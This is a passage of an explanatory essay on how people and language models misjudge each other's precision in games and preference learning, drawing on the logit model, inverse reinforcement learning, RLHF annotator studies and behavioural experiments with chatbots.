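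*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) has people and models play rock-paper-scissors against bots that follow fixed patterns. Against one bot, the models won 4.5 more rounds than they lost, compared with 2 more for people. Against another, people won 6.4 more rounds than they lost, while the models lost 6.4 more than they won, evidently because they failed to find a pattern that people could exploit. *LLM economicus?* (2024) similarly finds that GPT-4 Turbo judged the probabilities of gains more rationally than people did but distorted the probabilities of losses more.

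Language models can do better than people at a task under one condition and worse under another. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeats an experiment in which people forecast the next day's demand for a product. It measures how far a forecast moves in response to the latest figure, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). When demand was stable, the best response was 0, but people's forecasts moved by 0.59. When demand was unstable, the best response was 0.94, and people's forecasts moved by 0.89. The models reacted less than people in both cases, so they were closer to the best response when demand was stable and further from it when demand was unstable. A model that expected people to react as it does would overestimate their rationality in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

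## What does it cost a machine to overestimate a person's precision?

Many AI systems learn what a person wants from what the person chooses. In inverse reinforcement learning, the person demonstrates a task and the system infers the person's payoffs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to train chatbots, people say which of two answers is better. Most of these systems assume that people give a logit response, often with a λ that designers fix in advance. Researchers call such people "Boltzmann-rational".

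This differs from a game because the person may not be reasoning about the machine. Someone walking to a door may not care what a nearby robot expects, in which case the robot has no chain of beliefs to work through. But the robot doesn't know the person's payoffs, whereas Row could read Column's from the table.

### Two effects of a λ that is too high

Suppose a person with λ = 1 values tea 1 unit more than coffee, and so chooses tea 73 percent of the time. A machine that sees many of these choices but assumes λ = 2 will infer a difference of 0.5, because 2 × 0.5 equals 1 × 1 and so predicts the same 73 percent. In general, the machine infers the true difference multiplied by the true λ and divided by the assumed one, so overestimating a person's precision leads it to underestimate the strength of the person's preferences.

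If the machine overestimates the person's precision by the same factor in every choice, the differences between the inferred payoffs all shrink by the same factor, and the best option stays the best. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates any error of this kind. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the inferred payoffs still rank different ways of behaving in the correct order.

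The shrinking matters when the machine weighs the inferred payoff against a known cost. If tea costs 0.7 more to make, a difference of 1 justifies the expense and a difference of 0.5 doesn't. Misjudging precision also matters when people are more precise in some choices than in others. Suppose A is better than B by 1 and C is better than B by 2, but the person compares A with B carefully (λ = 2) and C with B hastily (λ = 0.5). A machine that assumes λ = 1 for both choices infers differences of 2 and 1, and wrongly concludes that A is better than C.

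When the machine has observed only a few choices, the main danger is overconfidence. Suppose it assigns equal probability to tea being better than coffee by 1 and worse by 1. If the person picks coffee once, the odds that they prefer coffee become e^λ to 1, which is 2.7 to 1 at λ = 1 and 148 to 1 at λ = 5. A machine that assumes λ = 5 therefore assigns a probability of more than 99 percent to the person preferring coffee, although someone who prefers tea and has λ = 1 would pick coffee 27 percent of the time.

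This overconfidence can make a machine stop asking too soon. The table shows what happens if it repeats the question until the odds reach 20 to 1 and then acts on the answer.

| True λ | Assumed λ | Questions asked, on average | Machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.9 | 5% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 3.0 | almost never |

Overestimating precision leads to many more mistakes here, while underestimating it costs two extra questions.

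### Assuming λ or measuring it

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar asymmetry in simulations. Simulated people moved around a grid of coloured squares, where each colour had its own payoff. A machine had to infer these payoffs from five pieces of feedback, which could be demonstrated routes, comparisons between two routes, or decisions about when to stop a robot.

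Ghosal and colleagues measured how much payoff the machine would lose by acting on what it had inferred. One version assumed λ = 1. Another first estimated λ from feedback about four sets of payoffs that it already knew, much as a choice between sure amounts measures Row's own precision. When the true λ was well below 1, assuming 1 did much worse than estimating λ, and estimating it did about as well as using the true value. When the true λ was above 1, assuming 1 did little harm.

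They explain the asymmetry partly by what the machine infers from a person's mistake. If the person chooses an option that is worse than the best one by d, a machine that assumes precision λ gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−λd) under the true payoffs. With d = 1 and λ = 5, this is less than 1 percent, so the machine nearly rules out the true payoffs.

They also claim that if the person never makes mistakes, the true payoffs fit the choices best whatever λ the machine assumes. They seem to overlook the denominator of the logit formula in their proof. Suppose tea is truly better by 1, so the person always chooses it. The formula gives that choice a higher probability if tea is better by 2, so the larger difference fits better at any λ above 0. In this example, though, the machine would still infer that tea is better.

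Underestimating λ made the inferred payoffs less accurate, although it barely worsened the machine's behaviour. It can also lead a machine to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In one simulation, people had a λ of 0.1 when demonstrating routes and 10 when comparing them. A machine that assumed 1 for both underestimated how reliable the comparisons were. Using the correct λ was particularly important for choosing which feedback to ask for.

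Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, who demonstrated routes under time pressure and compared routes at their own pace. Estimating λ improved the inferences from demonstrations but made no significant difference for comparisons, where people made few mistakes. The benefit was largest when the machine chose which kind of feedback to request. Ghosal and colleagues calculated the error bars as if the 35 trials were independent, but the trials came from the same seven people, so the results are less certain than they look.

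Estimating λ can partly make up for a wrong model of how people choose. When the simulated people were both short-sighted and overly attracted to extreme payoffs, the machine lost 37 percent of the achievable gain over random behaviour if it assumed λ = 1, 11 percent if it estimated λ, and 5 percent if it knew the exact biases. But estimating λ didn't help when people were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen.

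In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) also used simulated people on a grid. They paired four true values of λ with four assumed ones and gave the machine 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. With few demonstrations, the machine did best when it assumed a λ below the true one. Overall, a slight underestimate also seemed better than an overestimate, though the effect depended on the amount of data. In their other experiments, they gave the machine the λ that had generated the demonstrations, which a real system wouldn't know.

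### Updating λ while watching

A robot near a moving person can't measure λ beforehand, but it can update its estimate as the person moves. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) designed a small drone that did this. The drone predicted that people would walk straight to a known destination. At each moment, it used Bayes' rule to update its estimate of λ, as Row did earlier after watching Column take the smaller of two prizes. Steps towards the destination raised the estimate, and steps in other directions lowered it. The drone gradually discounted older steps, so its estimate could change when the person's behaviour did.

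With a high λ, the drone predicts that the person will stay near the straight path, and with a low λ, that they might go almost anywhere. The drone rejected any route with more than a 1 percent chance of collision at any single moment. As Fisac and colleagues acknowledge, checking each moment separately understates the risk over a whole flight, although the drone kept replanning as it gathered more data.

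They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated the drone flying among them with λ fixed at 0.05, fixed at 10, or updated continually:

- When people walked straight to the known destination, all three versions were about equally safe and fast.
- When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the version that updated λ kept a greater distance from them and also reached its own goal sooner.
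- When people went on to a destination the drone didn't know about, all three versions kept similar distances, but the one that updated λ was several seconds faster.

The two fixed values of λ were extreme, so the test doesn't show how much better updating λ is than using a well-chosen fixed value. The test also used recordings of people, who couldn't react to the drone, and this matched the drone's assumption that they wouldn't.

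The people who avoided the spill seemed imprecise only because the drone's model didn't include the spill, which is why Fisac and colleagues call λ "model confidence" instead of rationality. An overestimated λ can thus mean that the machine relies too heavily on its model of what a person wants. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues this line of work.

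### Estimating the precision of annotators

Annotators, the people who compare answers to train a chatbot, differ in expertise and attention. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes giving each annotator their own λ as a common way to model this.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate these values together with the payoffs, without using any questions with known answers. Because λ multiplies payoffs, choices alone don't determine the scale of either, so Shejole and colleagues fix the scale of the payoffs. They can still tell which annotators are more precise by comparing those who judge the same items.

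The method of Shejole and colleagues improved accuracy only slightly on real data. In 250,249 judgments of which of two faces was older, it ordered 79.21 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01 percent for a model with the same λ for everyone. For the difficulty of reading passages, accuracy rose from 68.04 to 69.59 percent. The face data already excluded workers who failed on easy pairs, which may have left little room for improvement. When the researchers added simulated workers who answered at random, always picked the same side or deliberately chose the wrong item, the model with a single λ became much less accurate, while theirs lost little accuracy.

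Their method allows a negative λ for people who tend to choose the worse item. This creates a further ambiguity, which *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) mentions when discussing an earlier method. Reversing the sign of every λ and every payoff leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so we can't tell from the choices alone whether most annotators are honest or most are choosing the opposite of what they believe.

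Disagreement can also look like imprecision. Faces have true ages, but annotators may reasonably disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better. Someone who consistently prefers short answers when most people prefer long ones would receive a low or negative λ, however carefully they chose. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) instead measures each annotator's reliability by estimating how often they report each preference given the true one, but it too assumes that every comparison has one true answer.

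### A different λ for every choice

A person may be precise in one comparison and misled in the next. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge how likely each choice was to reflect a cognitive bias, and assigned a lower λ to choices that were more likely to be biased. They tested this on questions designed to provoke these biases, with simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four.

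A chatbot trained with a precision parameter, λ, that varied from choice to choice gave the unbiased answer 67.6 percent of the time, up from 42.4 percent before training. Training with the same λ for every choice lowered the figure to about 1.7 percent for each of the four values tested.

The first effect above explains why changing a single λ didn't help. If people choose the biased answer three times as often as the other, a machine infers that the biased answer is better by ln 3 / λ. This difference is 1.1 at λ = 1 and 11 at λ = 0.1, but positive for any λ above 0. With a separate λ for choices of each answer, the logit formula favours the unbiased answer if its λ is more than three times that of the biased answer.

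The method depends on the judging model recognising the biases. When it identified a bias less than 55 percent of the time, training improved on a fixed λ by at most one percentage point. Horter and colleagues also used some questions with known answers to correct the judge and tune the method. They acknowledge a risk of paternalism, since the system gives less weight to people's stated preferences when another model classifies those preferences as mistaken.

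Response times could provide evidence about λ without such a judge. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *ResponseRank* (2025) draw on a psychological model in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. A larger payoff difference makes the evidence build up faster, and a higher threshold makes the person slower but more precise.

For example, one person might see a difference of 1 between two options, and another might see a difference of 0.5 but use twice as high a threshold. Both choose the better option equally often, but in this model the second person takes four times as long on average. We can therefore tell them apart by measuring decision times as well as choices, but not from choices alone. We would have to separate the time spent deciding from the time spent reading, which may be hard when the options are long chatbot answers.

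### When people do reason about the machine

Some people choose with the machine's response in mind, which makes the situation a game again. If a system uses people's stated preferences to allocate goods or tasks, they may have a reason to misstate them. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses payments to give people a reason to be honest. The payments also help to estimate λ, because the exact difference in payment between options is known.

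*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) distinguishes people who simply pursue their goal from people who act to teach the machine what the goal is. A teacher might take a longer route to make their destination obvious. A machine that wrongly expects teaching may read meaning into an ordinary detour, while one that wrongly expects none may miss a hint. The paper proves that the first mistake always leads to a worse result than the second.

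## Do people misjudge how noisy AI systems are?

A person who plays against a language model, or relies on its answers, has to guess how it will behave. Several experiments have studied what people expect of language models, but their results conflict on whether people expect models to be more rational than humans.

### A guessing game against chatbots

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the beauty contest in groups of three. The target was two thirds of the average guess, and the prize was £3. Every student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude, which the instructions called "advanced language models". Nobody saw any results until the end.

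The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by 18 points on average, while 38 percent guessed higher, by 7 points on average. Much of the drop in the average came from students who switched to 0, the Nash equilibrium. Three students chose 0 against people, and eleven chose it against the models. Without the zeros, the averages are 30.5 against people and 27.2 against the models.

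Some of this fall may come from practice, because everyone played against people first. In three of the four sessions, students had already played several versions of the game before this one. In those sessions, the average fell by only 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The share of zeros still tripled, from 5.6 to 16.7 percent, though this increase fell just short of statistical significance.

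The students who switched to 0 tended to be good at the game. Barak and Costa-Gomes classed students as having high reasoning ability if they chose 0 in a two-player version, where 0 can never lose, found the winning number when they knew the others' choices, and acted consistently with their own predictions. The paper gives the size of this group as 12 in one place and 17 in another. With either figure, about a third of the group chose 0 against the models, compared with about a tenth of the other students.

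In explaining their choices, six of the eleven students who chose 0 said that the models could work out that 0 was the right choice or would already know the game. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize. This is odd, because the prize is £3 however many people share it, so the players as a group gain nothing from a tie. But someone who prefers a certain £1 to a one-in-three chance of £3 might still want to share, and 0 is the only number on which three players could agree without each being tempted to go lower.

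The explanations matter because a guess of 0 doesn't by itself show that a student expected rational opponents. If the two models give the same answer, any lower number beats them, whatever that answer is. So a student who expected ChatGPT and Claude to make the same mistake also had a good reason to choose 0.

### Were the students wrong?

Two months earlier, Barak and Costa-Gomes had asked ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 to play the game, and both models chose 50. Claude picked 50 as a compromise between the highest and lowest possible targets, and ChatGPT because it was in the middle of the range. A player who picks at random also guesses 50 on average, so neither model went even one step beyond random play. The six students who expected the models to reason their way to 0 were wrong about these two.

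The students' mistake cost them nothing, since every guess below 50 won the £3. A guess of 28.6 would have hit the target exactly, and their average guess against people was almost the same. They would have been closer to the target if they had treated the models as they treated each other.

The instructions didn't mention version numbers, so students may have been thinking of stronger models. Alekseenko and colleagues found that later models mostly guess lower than people, so the students' expectation would be more accurate today. The experiment also used only one answer from each model. Those two answers were far from equilibrium, but they don't show how much each model's answers vary.

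### Predicting a model's choices directly

He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people for predictions instead of inferring them from play. In January 2025, 300 Americans recruited online made choices in nine problems and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose, on average, when it acted for a human user. They earned 10 cents for each prediction within 10 percent of the true average. The table shows four of the problems.

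| | People's own choices | Prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess in the beauty contest | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet at a 35% chance of tripling, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |

In every problem, the average prediction was at most about a fifth of the way from people's average choice to GPT-4o's.

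In the two games, this led people to underestimate the model's precision. Defecting in this prisoner's dilemma always earns 10 tokens more than cooperating. If we treat cooperation as an error, a logit player who cooperates 10 percent of the time has a λ of about 0.22 per token, while people's prediction of 51 percent implies a λ of about zero. But people who predicted cooperation may have expected kindness rather than error. In the other two problems, GPT-4o was more generous than people expected and bet less than they expected on a gamble with a small average gain. Neither difference seems to come from misjudging its precision.

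People's predictions also depended on their own choices. In the beauty contest, a person who guessed 10 points higher than someone else predicted that GPT-4o would guess about 4 points higher. This partly resembles the self-centred beliefs in McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's model. The effect was about as strong when He and colleagues asked another 300 people to predict other people's choices. People with more experience of AI tools showed no clear improvement on either count.

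Barak and Costa-Gomes's students expected models to guess lower than people, while He and colleagues' participants expected hardly any difference. The two groups probably understood the game to different degrees. The students came mostly from quantitative subjects and guessed 29 against each other. The online participants guessed 51 on average, about the same as if they had guessed at random. Someone who hasn't seen why guessing low is a good idea has no reason to expect a clever opponent to do it. This would also explain why the most able students were the most likely to switch to 0.

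In *When Trust Collides* (2025), people played a prisoner's dilemma against opponents they believed were either a language model or a simpler, rule-based program. Sixty percent of them thought the rule-based program gave more reliable results, but 83 percent condemned the language model more strongly than the program for betraying them. People don't usually blame an opponent for a random slip, so these participants may have seen the model's defections as deliberate.

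### Three Blotto tournaments

In the Colonel Blotto game, two players divide a fixed budget among several battlefields, and whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) presented the game as an election in which each candidate divides 100 campaign trips among nine states, and whoever wins more states wins the match. No single plan is best against every opponent, so a player has to think about what others will do.

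They held three tournaments, in which each plan played every other plan once:

- In the first, 205 people played only against each other.
- In the second, 207 people also faced one plan from each of several popular language models.
- In the third, 207 plans from people faced 207 plans from 26 models.

People took all of the top ten places in the second and third tournaments. This means little in the second, because models submitted only about a tenth of the plans. Models submitted half of the plans in the third, so that result is very unlikely to be chance. People won 4.63 states per match in the third tournament, and models won 4.37.

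The models differed widely in how well they did. The published scores imply that in the third tournament the average plan from a person won about 238 of its 413 matches, and the average plan from a model about 175. But Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294 wins, and Grok 4, GPT-5 and o3 also did better than the average person. Two small Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, averaged around 70. People's lead over the models therefore depends on which models were included, all of them from 2025 or earlier.

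People's plans hardly changed from one tournament to the next. The plan that won the first tournament also won the second and came fourth in the third. Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people responded more to the rules of the game than to who their opponents were, and treated models much like human competitors.

The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. People entered all three plans on the same form, and the prizes were signed books and a lunch, so many may have just entered the same numbers again. Even someone who predicted the models' plans perfectly could have had no reason to change the plan they had used against people. About half of the people made a serious effort in five states and put only a few trips into the other four. More than half of the models' plans in the third tournament were close to an even split, with at most one state getting more than 11 trips. Concentrating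 on five states wins the match against an even split, by five states to four.

A player in the beauty contest who expects more rational opponents knows to guess lower, but a Blotto player with the same expectation has no clear direction in which to adjust. The students' lower guesses are therefore better evidence about beliefs than the unchanged Blotto plans.

### What is noise in a language model?

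Many of the models' Blotto plans were poor, but they weren't random. In the third tournament, 43 percent of the numbers models assigned to states ended in 1, compared with 18.5 percent for people, probably because an even split gives each state 11. A careful opponent could have predicted such plans quite well. Calling a model noisy could therefore mean several things, including that it plays poorly or that it plays unpredictably.

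The most literal kind of noise comes from sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the program that runs it usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. GPT-4o's 10 percent cooperation rate, for example, is the probability it gave to the letter that stood for cooperating. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this variation prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from testing a model on a limited set of questions.

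A model's answer can also change when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models the same problems about everyday causes and effects. Small changes of wording often made both the models and the people fail. The people were right only 71 percent of the time, and the models tended to get the same problems wrong. Asking again in the same words doesn't remove errors of this kind, though rephrasing the question might.

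Other errors recur no matter how many times a model answers the same question. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates them from the rest using the standard statistical distinction between bias and variance. A model's bias is the error in its typical answer, and its variance is how much its answers scatter around it. The paper's variance includes the effects of both sampling and changes to the examples in the prompt.

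To see why the difference matters, suppose two models each answer 20 percent of yes-or-no questions wrongly. Model A has a 20 percent chance of error every time it answers. Model B always gives the same answer to the same question, and is wrong on a fifth of the questions. A user asks each question five times:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is wrong | 20% | 20% |
| The majority of five answers is wrong | 6% | 20% |
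| The answer is wrong when all five agree | 0.1% | 20% |

A user who thinks that either model is wrong 5 percent of the time misjudges the amount of error. Another user might know that the figure is 20 percent but mistake Model B for Model A, and so misjudge the kind of error. After seeing five identical answers, this second user thinks the chance that they are wrong is one in a thousand, when it is one in five. Learning the correct error rate wouldn't help, because this user already knows it.

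Measuring which kind of error a model makes is harder than the example suggests. *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the share of the total error that is variance. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) shows that, on multiple-choice questions, this measure counts all the error on a question as variance whenever the most common answer is correct. A model that gets a question wrong once in a hundred tries and one that gets it wrong forty times both score 100 percent on that question, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is erratic. The measure is still useful for deciding whether to ask a model again, since a majority of enough answers would be right in both cases.

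Asking a different model may not help much either. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged whether an argument changes a person's mind. Their judgments differed from people's 41 to 46 percent of the time, and the models agreed with each other considerably more than any of them did with people. A user who treats agreement between two models as independent confirmation makes the same mistake as the user who asked Model B five times. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) proposes finding such shared errors by having several models score the same classroom transcripts under several prompts. Errors that persist across models and prompts can't come from the choice of model or prompt.

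### Predicting where a model will fail

Model B's user could avoid its mistakes if they knew which questions it gets wrong. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people try to work this out. It defines the human generalization function as the rule people use to go from a model's answer on one question to an expectation about another.

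In their survey, people estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such pairs of estimates, with questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to predict them fairly well. People were more likely to revise their estimate after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

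These generalizations work well for people, whose abilities tend to be correlated, but they can fail for a language model. In some cases from the survey, people saw Llama 2 answer one question correctly, became more confident that it would answer another correctly, and were wrong. In one case, the model worked out an economic quantity but failed at basic arithmetic. In another, it tracked players swapping positions in a football match but got an almost identical problem wrong.

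Vafa and colleagues point out that a better model can therefore give its user worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries the first will probably give it only arithmetic, which it will always get right. A user who sees the second solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all three subjects, and if the questions are evenly divided among them, it will be wrong a third of the time.

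To see whether this happens in practice, they compared eight models, using BERT's predictions in place of new survey answers. People's expectations matched GPT-4 best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much. The differences under the second weighting were small, with scores ranging from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. These scores depend almost entirely on how much people doubted that a model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. They imply that, for every model, people put the chance of a correct answer to these questions at slightly above 60 percent.

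The survey showed people only one earlier answer, whereas a user who has worked with a model for months has seen many more. But *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI system's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence against this, and that they overestimated the AI's performance relative to their own. He et al. mention a study by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people expected a language model to find hard what people find hard.

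He and colleagues use a theoretical model to show how improving an AI system can harm someone who underestimates its faults. Suppose a person's average loss is 1 if she makes a decision by rough guess, and investigating it properly would leave her about as badly off. If an AI decides, her loss is the square of its error, but she thinks the error is half as large as it is. If the error is 2.1, she expects a loss of 1.1 from using the AI and decides for herself. If an improved version has an error of 1.9, she expects a loss of 0.9 and hands over the decision, but her actual loss is 3.6.

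People often see a model's answer before deciding whether to use it, so they can catch some of its mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured how well people do this on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Of the four kinds of support it tested, an explanation written by a language model was the most effective. Participants who received one agreed with 89 percent of the AI's correct answers but corrected only 47.5 percent of its wrong ones. Telling them how often the AI was wrong might have made them more cautious, but it wouldn't have helped them identify which answers to change.

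## Which model can describe misjudgement between people and AI systems?

People and language models seem to misjudge each other, sometimes expecting too much and sometimes too little. GPT-4o overestimated how closely people follow expected value. Participants in a study by He and colleagues underestimated how consistently GPT-4o would defect, while some of Barak and Costa-Gomes's students overestimated how well chatbots would reason. A model of these mistakes must let a player attribute either too much or too little precision to an opponent.

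### Models that only allow underestimation

In truncated QRE, players know the true distribution of precision up to a limit and ignore everyone above it. Rogers and colleagues define this distribution separately for each role, so people can fill one role and machines the other. Suppose people have precisions between 0 and 3, and machines between 10 and 30. A machine whose limit is above 3 has correct beliefs about the distribution of people's precision. A machine with a lower limit underestimates people's precision. Whatever its limit, a machine cannot overestimate their precision.

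When people face machines, the formula can leave a person's belief undefined. It rescales the shares of the machines below the person's limit, so there is nothing to rescale if every machine is above that limit. A researcher could avoid this by putting people and machines into one population, but then learning that the opponent is a machine would not change the person's belief.

Cognitive hierarchy has the same restriction, because players know the true proportions of all the levels below their own. A machine that reasons ten steps would therefore be right about nearly everyone. In level-k, a ten-step machine would instead expect everyone to reason nine steps. In guessing games, *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) puts OpenAI's o1 model at about three steps and people at just under two. A three-step player in level-k expects two-step opponents, so o1 would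 overestimate people only slightly.

### Beliefs without restrictions

SQRE allows any belief about the opponent's precision, so it can represent both underestimation and overestimation, but this also makes it hard to refute. Overestimation adds a further difficulty. Suppose a machine in Row's seat is certain that Column has λ = 20, although no person is that precise. The machine's expectation, and so the model's prediction, then depends heavily on what this imaginary Column believes, which the researcher has to make up. A Column with λ = 20 chooses L 12 percent of the time if he expects Row to choose U 55 percent of the time, and 88 percent of the time if he expects U 45 percent of the time.

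Weizsäcker's model, with its single attributed precision, is more restrictive. If Row thinks Column anticipates Row's play, Row must expect Column to play L with a probability between 20 and 50 percent in the example game. The model allows errors in either direction but doesn't predict which will occur.

### Beliefs tied to one's own precision

If players hold self-centred beliefs, meaning they think everyone is as precise as they are, a machine with λ = 20 will overestimate the precision of a person with λ = 1, and the person will underestimate the machine's. This prediction fits both GPT-4o's forecasts of people and people's predictions for GPT-4o.

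Noisy introspection makes a similar prediction if people and machines have different amounts of noise. Noise grows by a factor t at each step of introspection, so each player assumes the opponent's precision is their own divided by t. A machine therefore overestimates people only if it is more than t times as precise as they are. With Goeree and Holt's estimate of t = 4.1, a machine with precision λ = 20 assumes that a person with λ = 1 has λ = 4.9, while the person assumes that the machine has λ = 0.24. A machine with λ = 2 underestimates the same person, assuming λ = 0.49.

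Neither model predicts that people will play differently against machines than against other people, because attributed precision depends only on the player. Yet the students guessed lower against chatbots than against each other. Noisy introspection could explain this if t were smaller for machines, perhaps because people find a machine's reasoning easier to follow. Since t can't be less than 1, only precise students could then attribute much precision to a chatbot, which fits the finding that the most able students switched to 0 most often. But this adds another parameter, and the model still can't describe careless people who think that computers never make mistakes.

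### What overestimation costs

Suppose a machine in Row's seat plays the example game against a person with λ = 1 who chooses L 39 percent of the time. U is then worth 1.56 on average and D is worth 0.61. A very precise machine with a correct belief always chooses U and earns 1.56. A machine that expects Nash play assigns L a probability of 0.2, so it values both actions at 0.8. If it chooses each half the time, as in the Nash equilibrium, it earns 1.09. A Row with λ = 1 and correct beliefs earns 1.30, so a precise machine with a wrong belief can do worse than an imprecise person.

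The next table shows smaller mistakes by a perfectly precise machine that thinks Column anticipates its play.

| Precision the machine attributes to Column | Probability of L it expects | Machine chooses U | Machine earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.269 | 1.000 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.847 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.639 | 1.22 |
| no limit | 0.200 | 0.500 | 1.09 |

The machine loses nothing as long as it attributes less than ln 4 = 1.39 to Column, because it still expects Column to play L often enough to make U the better action.

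Noisy introspection predicts a more erratic loss from misjudgement. With t = 4.1, a machine with λ = 10 expects Column to choose L 27 percent of the time, chooses U 96 percent of the time and earns 1.53. A machine with λ = 20 thinks Column expects U 85 percent of the time and will therefore almost never choose L. It responds with D and earns only 0.61. A machine with λ = 300 reasons fairly exactly for two more steps, which brings it back to U. In this model, greater precision can make a machine earn less because it reasons further ahead than the person does.

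Real language models may avoid this loss because of how they choose between equally good actions. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play the example game with prizes of 1, 3 and 7 and one unit added to every payoff. When allowed to reason first, the models chose U in 95 to 99.7 percent of their answers at the largest prize. In every explanation Foster sampled from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then gave a reason for picking one action instead of randomising. A model that expects Nash play but always picks the action with the big prize would earn the full 1.56 against the person in our example.

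Foster also offered the models a random number generator. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna used it in most of their decisions, and they chose U about half the time at every prize. An opponent could then no longer profit measurably from their habits. But choosing U half the time against the person in our example would lower the models' earnings to about 1.09.

### Do language models know the payoffs?

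All of these models assume that players know the payoff table and can calculate expected payoffs from it. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with randomly generated zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The language model Qwen3.5-9B had to state equilibrium probabilities for both players. It succeeded if, in the best of its four answers, the players' combined gain from switching to their best responses was less than a fifth of the payoff range.

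| Method | 2 actions each | 3 actions each | 5 actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Equal probability for every action | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| Each player takes the action with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-9B trained on solved games | 100% | 97% | 61% |

Adding three solved examples to the instructions lowered the untrained model's success in the smallest games from 34 to 10 percent. Nie and colleagues conclude that the model recalls the solutions of familiar games and can't compute new ones. After training on games with two and three actions, it learned an approximate method that also worked in larger games. But it almost always failed when each player had 12 actions, unless most of those actions were clearly bad and left only a three-action game to solve.

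A player in a QRE, though, can respond to payoffs without solving for the equilibrium or being able to state its probabilities. The test also required answers in a strict format, which a larger Qwen model followed only 8 percent of the time. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly tested one small model on one kind of game. Still, their results show that a model can fail at a game for reasons that have little to do with its precision.

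### Do errors fall as they become more costly?

Within a game, language models do respond to the size of payoff differences. In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) had four models play all 144 two-action games in which each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4. They measured how strongly a model's choices depended on the difference between its two actions' expected payoffs when the opponent chooses between its actions by coin flip. For two versions of Qwen2.5 and for Llama 3.1, the dependence was about twice as strong as for people.

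These three models chose much like players who reason one step ahead and assume that the opponent chooses at random. Ferraz and colleagues could tell from a model's internal activity which action its own payoffs favoured, but not which action the opponent's payoffs favoured. Their statistical test was simple and may have missed this information. Even so, these models behave as if they underestimate people, although they are twice as precise. Self-centred beliefs can't explain this, but noisy introspection can, because it predicts overestimation only when the difference in precision is roughly fourfold.

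Raising every payoff in a game has much less effect. When Foster made all the prizes ten times as large, no model's average choices moved by more than 4.4 percentage points. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) also reports broadly similar play in a prisoner's dilemma after a tenfold increase. In logit terms, λ must have fallen roughly in proportion as the payoffs rose. This may be because the models weren't really paid, but McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found that higher payoffs also had little effect on people who were. For both people and AI systems, it may be better to measure precision relative to the spread of payoffs in each game.

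### Does precision stay the same across wordings?

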